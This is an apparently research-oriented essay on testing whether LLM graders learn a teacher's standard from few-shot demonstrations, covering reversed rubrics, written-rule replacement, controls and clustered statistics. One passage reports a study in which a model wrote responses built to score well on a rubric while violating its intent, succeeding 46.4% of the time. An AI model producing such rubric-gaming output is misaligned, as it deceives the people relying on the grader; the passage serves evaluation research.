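Most of the models could follow an arbitrary rule. When the prompt defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe, most of them classified more than 95% of texts about sports and school subjects correctly. Most also applied the rule to harmful requests, labelling them all safe because none mentioned a ball sport. The Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of those requests wrong. General trouble following instructions therefore can't explain why models resisted the altered safety definitions. A conflict with what they had learned about safety is a better explanation.

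These prompts told the graders to answer without explaining themselves, which may have worsened their results. In the experiments on critical-thinking essays, accuracy under held-out rubrics rose by about ten points when the model wrote a justification before answering. The models also date from 2026 or earlier, and they varied a lot in how they responded to new definitions. GPT-5.2 was among the most responsive and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Responsiveness had no reliable relation to accuracy, so the grader that agrees best with people won't necessarily follow a changed standard.

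### Reversing the rubric

Reversing a criterion should reverse the verdict on the same answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has criteria written by clinicians. Two models, Gemma and LLaMA, had replied to the patients. A third, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B graded the replies under both versions. Its verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's replies and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

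These figures are weaker evidence that the grader ignores its rubric than they first appear. A change in either direction counted as a success, so a grader that tossed a coin would have scored 50%. In nearly all the failures, the grader said both times that the reply violated the criterion (824 of 832 for Gemma and 646 of 677 for LLaMA).

Some of those double rejections may have been correct. If the original criterion is "recommends a low dose" and the reversed one is "recommends a high dose", a reply that mentions no dose fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the rewritten criteria had the opposite meaning, but a reply can still fail two opposite criteria. Wording the reversal as "does not recommend a low dose" would avoid the problem.

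The grader was also weak. In a second test, Bagaria and colleagues left the criterion unchanged and had Mistral-7B write one reply to satisfy it and another to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%; random guessing would give 25% for each. A model that struggles to tell a good reply from a bad one will also struggle with a reversed rubric, whatever its prior, so we can't infer much from the reversed-rubric result about the much larger models that people now use as graders.

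In the study's other experiment, a small classifier learned to predict Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts from the criteria, without the replies. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the replies. This could mean that the wording of a criterion influences the grader, or that some criteria are so hard to meet that "violated" is usually the right answer. In either case, a grader could score well on a test made up of such criteria without reading the replies.

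### Standards that depart from the prior

When a standard agrees with the model's prior, correct verdicts don't show that the model learned anything from the examples, so the informative test items are those on which the two differ. If the standard and the prior agree on 95% of items, a grader that ignores its examples will be right on those 95%, and one that learns the standard perfectly can gain only 5 points.

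Standards can depart from the prior to different degrees, and each needs its own reading:

| Relation to the prior | A puddle standard of this kind | How a grader that ignores the examples would do |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | One point for each scientific idea | Well |
| Differs in part | The same, but no credit without the sun's heat | Well overall, badly on answers that leave out the sun |
| Unrelated | One point for each colour the pupil mentions | Badly, except by luck |
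| Opposed | Fewer points for more ideas | Very badly |

The ball-sports results suggest that the unrelated standard is too easy a test, even though a grader has no existing rule about colours to fall back on. A grader may pick up a rule about colours at once and still apply ordinary science marking when the teacher changes one detail of a familiar standard. An opposed standard has a different weakness, because a grader can do well on it by reversing its own verdicts without learning any of the details.

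The partly different standard is therefore the most useful, if the evaluator looks separately at the answers it affects. Suppose 20 of 100 pupils leave out the sun's heat but give at least one other idea. A marker who applied the old rule perfectly would give the other 80 answers the correct score under the new rule, but none of these 20. If demonstrations raise the number of correct scores to 90 and all the gain comes from the 20 answers, the grader is applying the new rule to half of them. A gain on the other 80 could have come from the scale or the prior. A held-out rubric is as useful only if it gives many answers a score that the prior would not.

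The safety and reversed-rubric experiments changed written instructions, so they don't show whether examples can change a grader's verdicts when instructions fail to. The indirect evidence is mixed. Large models follow flipped labels in their examples, sometimes only after dozens of them, which suggests that enough examples can overcome a strong prior. Giving graders examples that a person had graded also brought their verdicts slightly closer to that person's. But when GPT-4o did not follow false reference answers, adding examples hardly helped, while a more forceful instruction did. Answering the question would require giving one grader the same altered standard once in words and once in examples, and none of these experiments does that.

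### Replacing the examples with a written rule

Now suppose that the grader does apply the teacher's standard, and that it couldn't have done so from its prior. The examples may still have done no more than a sentence could. The replacement test checks this:

1. Have a person or a model write down the rule that the demonstrations seem to follow.
2. Remove the demonstrations from the grader's prompt and put in the rule.
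3. Grade new items by the rule alone.
4. Compare the results with those of the zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

If the grader is right on 60% of answers zero-shot, 78% with the six demonstrations and 75% with the rule, then the rule reproduces 15 of the 18 points that the demonstrations add. The teacher could use the rule instead of the demonstrations, and could also read it, correct it and show it to her pupils.

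A rule can perform well without being the teacher's own. "Give full marks to long answers that mention the process of evaporation" fits her six demonstrations and may predict her scores for most of the class. Only conflict items would show that it isn't her rule. The model that writes the rule also has a prior, and might produce "one point for each scientific idea" because school science is usually marked that way. A useful control is to show the model the six answers without their scores and ask what rule a teacher would probably use. If that rule works just as well, seeing the scores didn't help.

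Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, automated most of this procedure for pairs of chatbot responses where someone had picked the better one. A model proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the software keeps the principles that agree with the human choices more often than they disagree and apply to at least a tenth of the pairs. The final list, which the researchers call a constitution, goes into a new prompt without the pairs.

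The method, which draws principles from example choices, was tested on standards that agreed with the model's prior, were unrelated to it or opposed it. The clearest result comes from reversing every human choice in the AlpacaEval dataset. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices when simply asked to pick the better response. With principles drawn from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed choices on 65 new pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with principles that GPT-4o had written, so a sound rule can fail because the grader can't follow it.

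The 66% is strong evidence that words alone can push a capable grader against its prior, but weaker evidence that the words captured the standard. A grader that reversed GPT-4o's ordinary verdicts would have agreed with about 73% of the same choices, so the principles conveyed somewhat less than "do the opposite". The researchers repeated the experiment with 324 pairs for each half, and agreement was 61% with the principles and 34% without them.

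Some of the principles that best fit human choices describe surface features. In AlpacaEval, people preferred the response with a numbered list in 73% of the pairs to which that principle applied. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, the principle of choosing the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of choices. Probably nobody chose a response because it was too long. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles may only correlate with the choices, and that very different lists of principles can explain the same data equally well.

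### Who is applying the rule?

A rule in the prompt doesn't necessarily determine the verdicts. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, point out that a list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them. One principle may favour the more detailed response and another the shorter one, so the grader has to decide which matters more. They compared two ways of using the same list. In one, a model read all the principles and chose a response. In the other, a model judged which response each principle favoured, and the response favoured by more principles won. They also tried refining the list by discarding weak principles and rewriting doubtful ones based on cases where they failed. They averaged the results over six models and three collections of human choices.

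| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy, majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two methods | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the original list, the model beat the vote by almost four points. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the model could fill gaps in the list with its own preferences, in which case some of its accuracy came from its prior. The refined principles nearly closed the gap, so poor wording was part of the problem. Models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself on a repeat run about 81% of the time.

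*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking sign that graders need little from the rules in their prompts. The researchers compared six ways of deriving a rubric, five of them from human choices, and tested each on up to 3,000 new pairs from each of four collections. Average accuracy ranged from 65% to 69%. The highest, 68.7%, came from Auto-Rubric, a method that produces 20 criteria. On the one collection where the researchers checked, only 3% of those criteria, or fewer than one, applied to a typical prompt. If the other collections are similar, the graders must have reached many of their verdicts without a relevant criterion.

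That makes a no-rule baseline essential. In the same study, the smallest of the three graders, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the researchers' improved rubric than with no rubric. An evaluator who compared the improved rubric only with the original would have seen a gain.

In the first version of the rubric, Roy and colleagues favoured criteria on which the two responses often differed, but such criteria don't necessarily predict which response is preferred. Responses may often differ in length, for example, but if the longer one wins only about half the time, length doesn't help predict the choice. When they kept only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%.

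A rule can also be well intended but too loosely worded. Roy and colleagues describe a grader with the criteria "helpful, factual, and clear" that might reward a fluent answer promising 60 days to return a purchase when the shop allows 30. To find such failures, they had one model write responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and a second model check whether the responses did so. The attacks worked 46.4% of the time on the original rubric and 36.0% after revisions to its wording. These attacks are machine-written conflict items, and they would be a suitable test for a rule derived from demonstrations.

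### Rules that run without a language model

One way to stop a grader from filling gaps with its own opinions is to turn the rule into a computer program. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs that score a response, and used no language model in the final grading. For each program, Claude saw one of ten general rubrics, such as relevance or clarity, and ten labelled examples. The examples came from a set of up to 500 labelled pairs, which the researchers also used to choose the best programs and combine their votes.

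The programs could use only simple operations on text, such as counting shared words, measuring sentences or looking for names and numbers. They still picked the right response 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The results differ widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose the better response | Programs | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8% | 96.4% |
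| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 95.1% |
| MultiPref | People | 72.2% | 68.4% |
| PandaLM | People | 70.4% | 82.6% |
| Preference-700K | People and models | 67.8% | 72.1% |

The programs did best on Prometheus, where GPT-4 had written each response to earn a particular score and a small classifier had already nearly matched a full language model. On MultiPref they beat GPT-5. A program that counts words can't understand an argument, so similar accuracy on these datasets doesn't show that a few-shot grader can. Like the nearest-example baseline, these programs test how accurate a grader can be using only surface features, but they use features that hold across the whole dataset, while the baseline relies on one similar example.

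The programs also seem to have learned little that was specific to each dataset. The researchers ran each set of programs on the other four datasets, after readjusting the selection and cut-offs with labelled pairs from the new dataset. Accuracy averaged only 1.6 points lower than with programs written for that dataset. This matches the finding that examples on another topic helped as much as matched ones, and it suggests that the programs rewarded qualities that nearly all these standards share.

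We can't tell how much the ten examples contributed. Removing the rubrics from Claude's instructions but keeping the examples lowered accuracy on four of the five datasets, including a drop from 81.1% to 66.6% on JudgeLM. To use the method as a replacement test, an evaluator would also need programs written from the rubrics alone.

A program could grade the puddle question by looking for words such as "sun", "gas", "air" and "fastest". It would mark most of the class quite well, but it would also give full marks to "The sun did not send the fastest particles into the air as gas." The teacher can read the program to see why. Huang and colleagues used a coding assistant to find and remove bonuses for bullet points and headings in their grading programs. Reformatting one of two equally good responses changed the programs' verdict 23% of the time before the edit and 14% after it. The researchers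 expect programs to struggle with complex reasoning, where the words used are a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

### Standards that resist being put into words

Sometimes a grader does much worse with a rule than with the examples the rule came from. This may be because the examples contain something hard to put into words. A teacher who marks short stories may recognize a good ending without being able to say what makes it good, and six graded stories might convey more than any rubric she could write. Findeis and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when GPT-4o agreed slightly less with ordinary human choices after receiving principles drawn from those choices. They suggest that the model focused on the short list of principles and lost a subtler understanding it already had.

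But replacing the examples with a written rule can fail for more ordinary reasons, which an evaluator should check first. The rule may be badly written, as GPT-3.5's was when it took four film reviews to be about comedy. Choosing and wording the principles better raised Clifford and colleagues' majority vote by four points. The grader may also be unable to follow the rule, as GPT-3.5-Turbo was with the reversed choices.

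Another possible explanation is that the list of criteria is right but lacks weights. To test this, Clifford and colleagues trained programs on the human choices to learn how much each principle should count. With the original principles, the best program reached 61.3%, barely above the 60.7% of a simple vote. Missing weights therefore don't seem to have been the main problem, at least in those collections. The main problem may have been human inconsistency, since no rule can predict choices that people would make differently the next day.

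Explanations may recover some of what a list of rules leaves out. In the experiment on imitating individual annotators, graders improved most when the prompt included each person's spoken reasons along with their choices. Like rules, those reasons were in words, but they applied to particular cases and nobody had to turn them into a general rule.

Testing a prompt with both the rule and the demonstrations helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose the rule alone gives 75% accuracy and the demonstrations alone give 78%. If the two together also give 78%, the rule adds nothing to the demonstrations, and their three-point advantage depends on something the rule left out. If they give 84%, each supplies something the grader didn't get from the other. The evaluator can then read the answers that the grader judged correctly only with the combined prompt and try to write the missing part of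 the rule. If several people try and fail to reproduce the gain on new answers, it is more likely that this part of the standard is hard to put into words.

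## How should a study be built to tell the explanations apart?

Each control described so far rules out only some explanations of a few-shot gain. For example, rescaling can't detect copying, and removing look-alikes can't detect a grader that rewards length. To find out why demonstrations helped, a study has to run several controls on the same test answers and compare the results answer by answer.

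### The conditions and their order

Before the AI grades anything, the teacher splits her graded answers into three groups, one to supply demonstrations, one for developing the prompt and one for the final test. She keeps all of a pupil's work in the same group. She scores the demonstrations a second time under another rubric, and she writes and scores the conflict items before she sees any of the grader's results.

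Every prompt then has the same instructions and the same rubric, and the conditions differ as follows:

| Condition | Compare it with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, run twice | Itself | How many verdicts change by chance |
| Zero-shot scores, rescaled with the demonstrations | Zero-shot | How much a better use of the scale could explain |
| Matched demonstrations | Rescaled zero-shot | Whether anything is left to explain |
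| Nearest-example baseline | Matched demonstrations | How far copying alone would get |
| Demonstrations with look-alikes replaced | Matched demonstrations | Whether the gain needs near-copies of the test answers |
| Same demonstrations, scored under another standard | Matched demonstrations | Whether the gain needs this teacher's scores |
| Zero-shot and matched demonstrations on conflict items | The gain on ordinary answers | Whether the grader follows the standard or surface features |
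| A written rule in place of the demonstrations | Matched demonstrations | Whether a few sentences would have done as well |

The teacher should start with the conditions that take the least work. Rescaling needs only the zero-shot scores for the demonstrations, and the nearest-example baseline needs no language model to do the grading. If matched demonstrations improve on neither the rescaled scores' accuracy nor their ranking of answers within a question, there is little left to explain and the teacher can stop. She should set this stopping rule in advance, because otherwise she may be tempted to keep running comparisons until one comes out well.

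When the teacher removes look-alike demonstrations, she should replace them with other answers that have the same scores, so that the prompt's length and mix of scores stay the same. Any replacement can change the result, so she should also run a version in which she replaces the same number of demonstrations at random. In the condition with another standard, the prompt has to name that standard.

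### An invented example

Suppose the teacher tests a grader on 400 ordinary answers and 100 conflict items. All the figures here are made up.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70% |
| Zero-shot, rescaled | 74% |
| Matched demonstrations | 82% |
| Same demonstrations, scored under another standard | 73% |
| Matched demonstrations, look-alikes replaced | 78% |
| Conflict items, zero-shot | 64% |
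| Conflict items, matched demonstrations | 61% |

Few-shot examples improve the grader by 12 points, and no simple explanation tested here accounts for all of that gain. Rescaling reproduces only 4 points. When the examples carry scores from another standard, the gain is only 3 points, so the reply format and a general sense of the task can't explain all of it. When examples that closely resemble the work being graded are removed, the gain is still 8 points, so the grader can't have been relying only on near-copies.

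A teacher who stopped there couldn't tell whether the grader had worked out her standard, because a grader that had learned to reward long answers with the stock phrase would produce the same pattern. Such a grader would separate answers that had the same zero-shot score, which rescaling can't do. It would lose most of its gain under another standard if high scores no longer went with the phrase. It would keep much of its gain without look-alikes, because other answers from the class also contain the phrase.

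The conflict items count against the teacher's conclusion. If the demonstrations had taught the grader which ideas earn marks, its accuracy should have improved on answers where the ideas and the phrase point to different marks, but it fell from 64% to 61%. The grader may still have learned something about the ideas and lost the benefit by also learning to reward the phrase. Testing it on matched pairs of answers, with and without the phrase, would show whether that happened. Either way, the 12-point gain is good evidence that the grader will do better on similar answers, but it is a poor guide to answers that look different.

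The gain can't be split into 4 points for the scale, 4 for look-alikes, 3 for whatever carries over from another standard and 1 for the teacher's own standard, because the same answer can count in more than one part. Suppose the zero-shot grader scored an answer 3, the teacher scored it 4, and the demonstrations include a near-copy that earned 4. Either rescaling or copying would correct the score. If each corrects 4 answers in every 100 and breaks none, together they may correct anywhere from 4 to 8. Some answers may also need two changes at once, and those would not show up in either control alone.

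The 3 points under another standard are also a net figure. The examples may have corrected the format on 7 answers in 100 and led the grader to apply the wrong rule on 4, so comparing conditions directly is safer than subtracting. The grader without look-alikes is right on 78% of answers, and the rescaled zero-shot grader is right on 74%. If rescaling with the replacement demonstrations also gives 74%, neither near-copies nor a better scale can explain the remaining 4 points. The teacher can also list which answers each condition gets right and count the overlaps.

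### Could the gain be chance?

*Autorubric* reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash judged chemistry students' answers against yes-or-no criteria, first without demonstrations and then with five. It made 819 decisions each time. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, as 54 decisions changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

Because both prompts judged the same items, the 733 decisions that were right both times or wrong both times tell us nothing about the difference. McNemar's test uses only the 86 that changed. If the demonstrations made no difference, a changed decision should be as likely to improve as to get worse, as in 86 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is

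(54 − 32)² ÷ (54 + 32) = 484 ÷ 86 ≈ 5.6

This gives p ≈ 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. The gain is significant at the usual 5% threshold.

But the test assumes that the 86 changes are independent, and they probably aren't. The 819 decisions cover only 121 student answers, each judged on six to eight criteria. Two of the criteria for one question are about whether the student explained a relationship fully or only partially, so a grader that reads an answer more strictly may change its verdict on both. For this reason, *Autorubric* does not use McNemar's test and treats the gain as descriptive.

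A standard correction shows how little it would take to change the verdict. If the changes within an answer correlate at ρ and each answer has m decisions, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m at about 6.9, which allows for some answers having more criteria than others, a correlation of 0.08 lowers the statistic from 5.6 to 3.8 and raises p to 5%. The published totals don't show the actual correlation, but 0.08 is small for verdicts on the same piece of writing.

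Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that estimates the effect from the data. Let d be +1 for a decision that improved, −1 for one that got worse and 0 for the rest, and let d̄ be the average. For each cluster, here a student's answer, add up d − d̄, then square the total. The standard error of the gain is

√(sum of the squared totals) ÷ number of decisions

Two improvements add roughly 2² = 4 to the sum if they are in the same answer, but 1² + 1² = 2 if they are in different answers. Miller found that clustering more than tripled the standard error of a model's score on one reading test, where many questions were about the same passage.

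The 121 answers are also grouped by question, and there are only four questions, which is too few to show much about how the grader would do on a fifth. If the demonstrations did nothing, the chance that accuracy would rise on all four questions or fall on all four is 2 × (½)⁴ = 12.5%, so no result from four questions could pass a simple sign test at the 5% level.

A larger sample would show whether the gain was real, but not what caused it. The demonstrations were other students' answers to the same four questions, so they could have taught the grader what a criterion meant, but they could also have shown it how good answers were worded, how strict the human graders were, or near-copies of the answers it had to grade. *Autorubric* reprints earlier results showing how much the question can matter on these data. A smaller model was right 86.8% of the time when it was tested on the questions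 it had been trained on, but only 61% to 69% of the time when the researchers trained it on three questions and tested it on the fourth. A study could replace the demonstrations with graded answers to another of the four questions, along with that question's criteria, and measure how much of the 2.7-point gain remained.

### Other demonstrations in other orders

The comparison drew only one set of examples per criterion, and another set might have given a different gain. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples, each in the same ten orders, on classification and reasoning tasks with 15 models, mostly small open ones. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.25 points between sets and 1.97 between orders of the same set, so shuffling the examples changed accuracy almost as much as replacing them.

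Far larger effects are possible. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orderings of the same five examples. This result comes from one model and one prompt, so it doesn't show how common such large effects are. By contrast, *S-GRADES* (2026) drew examples for essay grading three times and found that the standard deviation of weighted kappa was only 0.005 to 0.011 for each of three models. With only three draws, the true standard deviation could plausibly be six times the measured one, but the similar results across three models make a large effect less likely.

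The order of the examples can also distort the comparison between matched and mismatched demonstrations. Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, tested 117 few-shot prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5's scores leaned toward the score of the last example, and this affected them more than how many examples had each score. GPT-4 was much less affected. When the teacher rescores her six answers under another standard, the last one may go from 4 points to 0, which could lower the grader's scores regardless of the rule it had learned. She can prevent this by trying many orders and using the same ones in both conditions.

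Testing more answers doesn't make up for using a single set of demonstrations. For n independent answers and D sets, the standard error of the average gain is roughly

√(v ÷ n + u ÷ D)

Here v is the variance of the change across answers, and u is the variance of the gain across sets. If sets differ by 2.25 points, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, a study with one set can't get its standard error below 2.25 points, however many answers it tests. With ten sets, the limit falls to about 0.7 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same argument about the choice of prompt and judge, and shows in simulations that ordinary confidence intervals become more misleading as the number of items grows.

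Running the same prompt again doesn't solve the problem either. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on splitting the variation in scores by source, notes that agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions only about that one prompt and model. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, one grader gave identical scores on every rerun at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, but at 0.5, 22% of its scores varied by more than a point. The stability at 0 doesn't show how the grader would have scored with other demonstrations.

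The tutorial also separates variation that raises or lowers all scores from variation that changes the ranking of the answers, and the teacher should do the same with her draws.

### Resampling whole questions

With several questions and several sets of demonstrations, bootstrapping is the simplest way to get a confidence interval. It treats the study's own data as a stand-in for the wider world and draws new samples from them:

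1. Pick questions at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original study. Keep all the answers to each question together.
2. For each picked question, pick sets of demonstrations in the same way.
3. Calculate the accuracy of every condition on this new sample, and the differences between them.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of each difference is its confidence interval.

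Picking single answers instead of whole questions would make the interval too narrow, for the same reason that McNemar's test was too confident. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, and cites work by Messing which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The method needs a fair number of questions, preferably dozens. Four questions allow only 35 different samples, and one or two questions dominate many of them.

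### How many answers are enough?

Telling two gains apart takes far more data than detecting one. For a single gain of size δ, the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* simplifies to

n ≈ 7.85 × v ÷ δ²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In Miller's example, v is 1/9, and detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 independent questions. For right-or-wrong verdicts, v is the share of answers that change between right and wrong, minus the square of the gain.

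Suppose v is 0.27 in the teacher's study, which means that a little over a quarter of the answers change. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes about 850 answers. To detect a difference of 5 points between the gain on ordinary answers and the gain on conflict items, she has to add the two variances:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.27 + 0.27) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,700 in each group

That is four times as many answers in total. Her invented result is easier to detect, because a gain of 12 points on ordinary answers and a loss of 3 on conflict items differ by 15 points. With 400 ordinary answers and 100 conflict items, that difference is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction. She can say that the gain was smaller on conflict items, but not that the demonstrations made the grader worse there, because the 3-point loss is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

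Comparing conditions on the same answers takes less data. She measures the gains from matched demonstrations and from those scored under another standard against the same zero-shot result, so the difference between the gains is 82% minus 73%, or 9 points. Smaller differences are still hard to detect. If replacing look-alikes changes the result on 16% of answers, she would need nearly 800 answers to confirm a drop of 4 points, twice as many as she has.

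All these numbers assume independent answers and an average over enough sets of demonstrations. If each question has m = 20 answers and the correlation between their changes is ρ = 0.05, the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is 1.95, so she would need almost twice as many answers. Conflict items are also clustered, so four versions of one answer, with and without the phrase and with right and wrong science, don't count as four independent answers.

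A study with this many conditions will also produce some statistically significant differences by chance. The teacher can choose one main comparison beforehand and correct the others for multiple testing. Software such as *evalci* (2026) applies that correction to every pair of models compared, including any the researcher doesn't report. It also calculates clustered standard errors and sample sizes.

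### Choosing a prompt without using the test

Even a careful test can mislead if researchers used its answers to choose the prompt. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tested a program that rewrites prompts based on a model's mistakes. On 64 legal questions, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the program had no access to the test questions, and to 95.3% when it did.

Most leaks are less obvious. Suppose the teacher tries ten equally good sets of demonstrations, and the measured accuracy of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest-scoring set will look about 4.6 points better than it is. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied on 24 development examples, then differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones. Mitra and Mahmud found an average gain of 7.9 points on the answers used to choose prompts and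 5.2 on new ones. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also found a smaller gain on new topics than on the 24 tasks used for selection. It attributes the gap to choosing from a small sample with a noisy judge, not to memorization.

Made-up answers save real ones but bring a different risk. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organization RAND tested five ways of building graders. One was DSPy, a program that searches for better instructions and demonstrations. For its validation data, GPT-4.1 wrote responses intended to earn a particular score, and a second model graded them. The researchers kept a response only if its grade matched the intended score. The table shows the average error as a share of the score range, first with a plain rubric and then with the optimized prompt.

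| Model | School essays, plain | School essays, optimized | Harmful requests, plain | Harmful requests, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.202 | 0.098 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.319 | 0.114 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.333 | 0.105 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.300 | 0.146 | 0.149 |

Across the study's four benchmarks, optimization increased the error in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. Dev and colleagues conclude that prompt optimization and model-rewritten rubrics often added noise or overfitted to the synthetic validation data. That is a likely explanation, since answers written to earn 2 points may differ from pupils' real answers that earned 2. It may not be the only one, because four of the five models had exactly the same error, 0.188, with optimized prompts on a biology benchmark. This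 looks more like graders giving nearly every item the same score than like overfitting. The models are also no longer current, and DSPy changed the instructions along with the examples, so the result is more a warning about tuning on synthetic answers than a measurement of what demonstrations do.

Even if the teacher keeps test answers out of the tuning, picking the demonstrations that work best on development answers from the same class will tend to favour ones that clearly display the class's stock phrase. The higher score on her test answers will be genuine, but she will have selected for template matching. Tuning on conflict items can help, as long as the final test uses new ones built around other surface features.

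The controls also need separate development answers, because the researcher has to choose the similarity threshold, the rescaling method and the embedding for the nearest-example baseline. If the researcher spends a week improving the few-shot prompt and five minutes on the baseline, part of the measured gain will come from that difference in effort.

### What to report

- The number of questions, writers and answers in the test, and what the demonstrations share with them.
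- The full prompt for each condition, with the demonstrations, their scores and their order.
- Accuracy, kappa and rank correlation within questions, for every condition and for the rescaled zero-shot scores and the nearest-example baseline.
- How many answers improved and how many got worse, next to the number that changed when the same prompt ran twice.
- The number of demonstration sets and orders, and the spread of results across them.
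- Confidence intervals from resampling whole questions, with the main comparison named in advance.
- Results on conflict items, separately from the rest, and who wrote and scored them.
- Every prompt, demonstration set and threshold the researchers tried, and which answers they used to choose among them.
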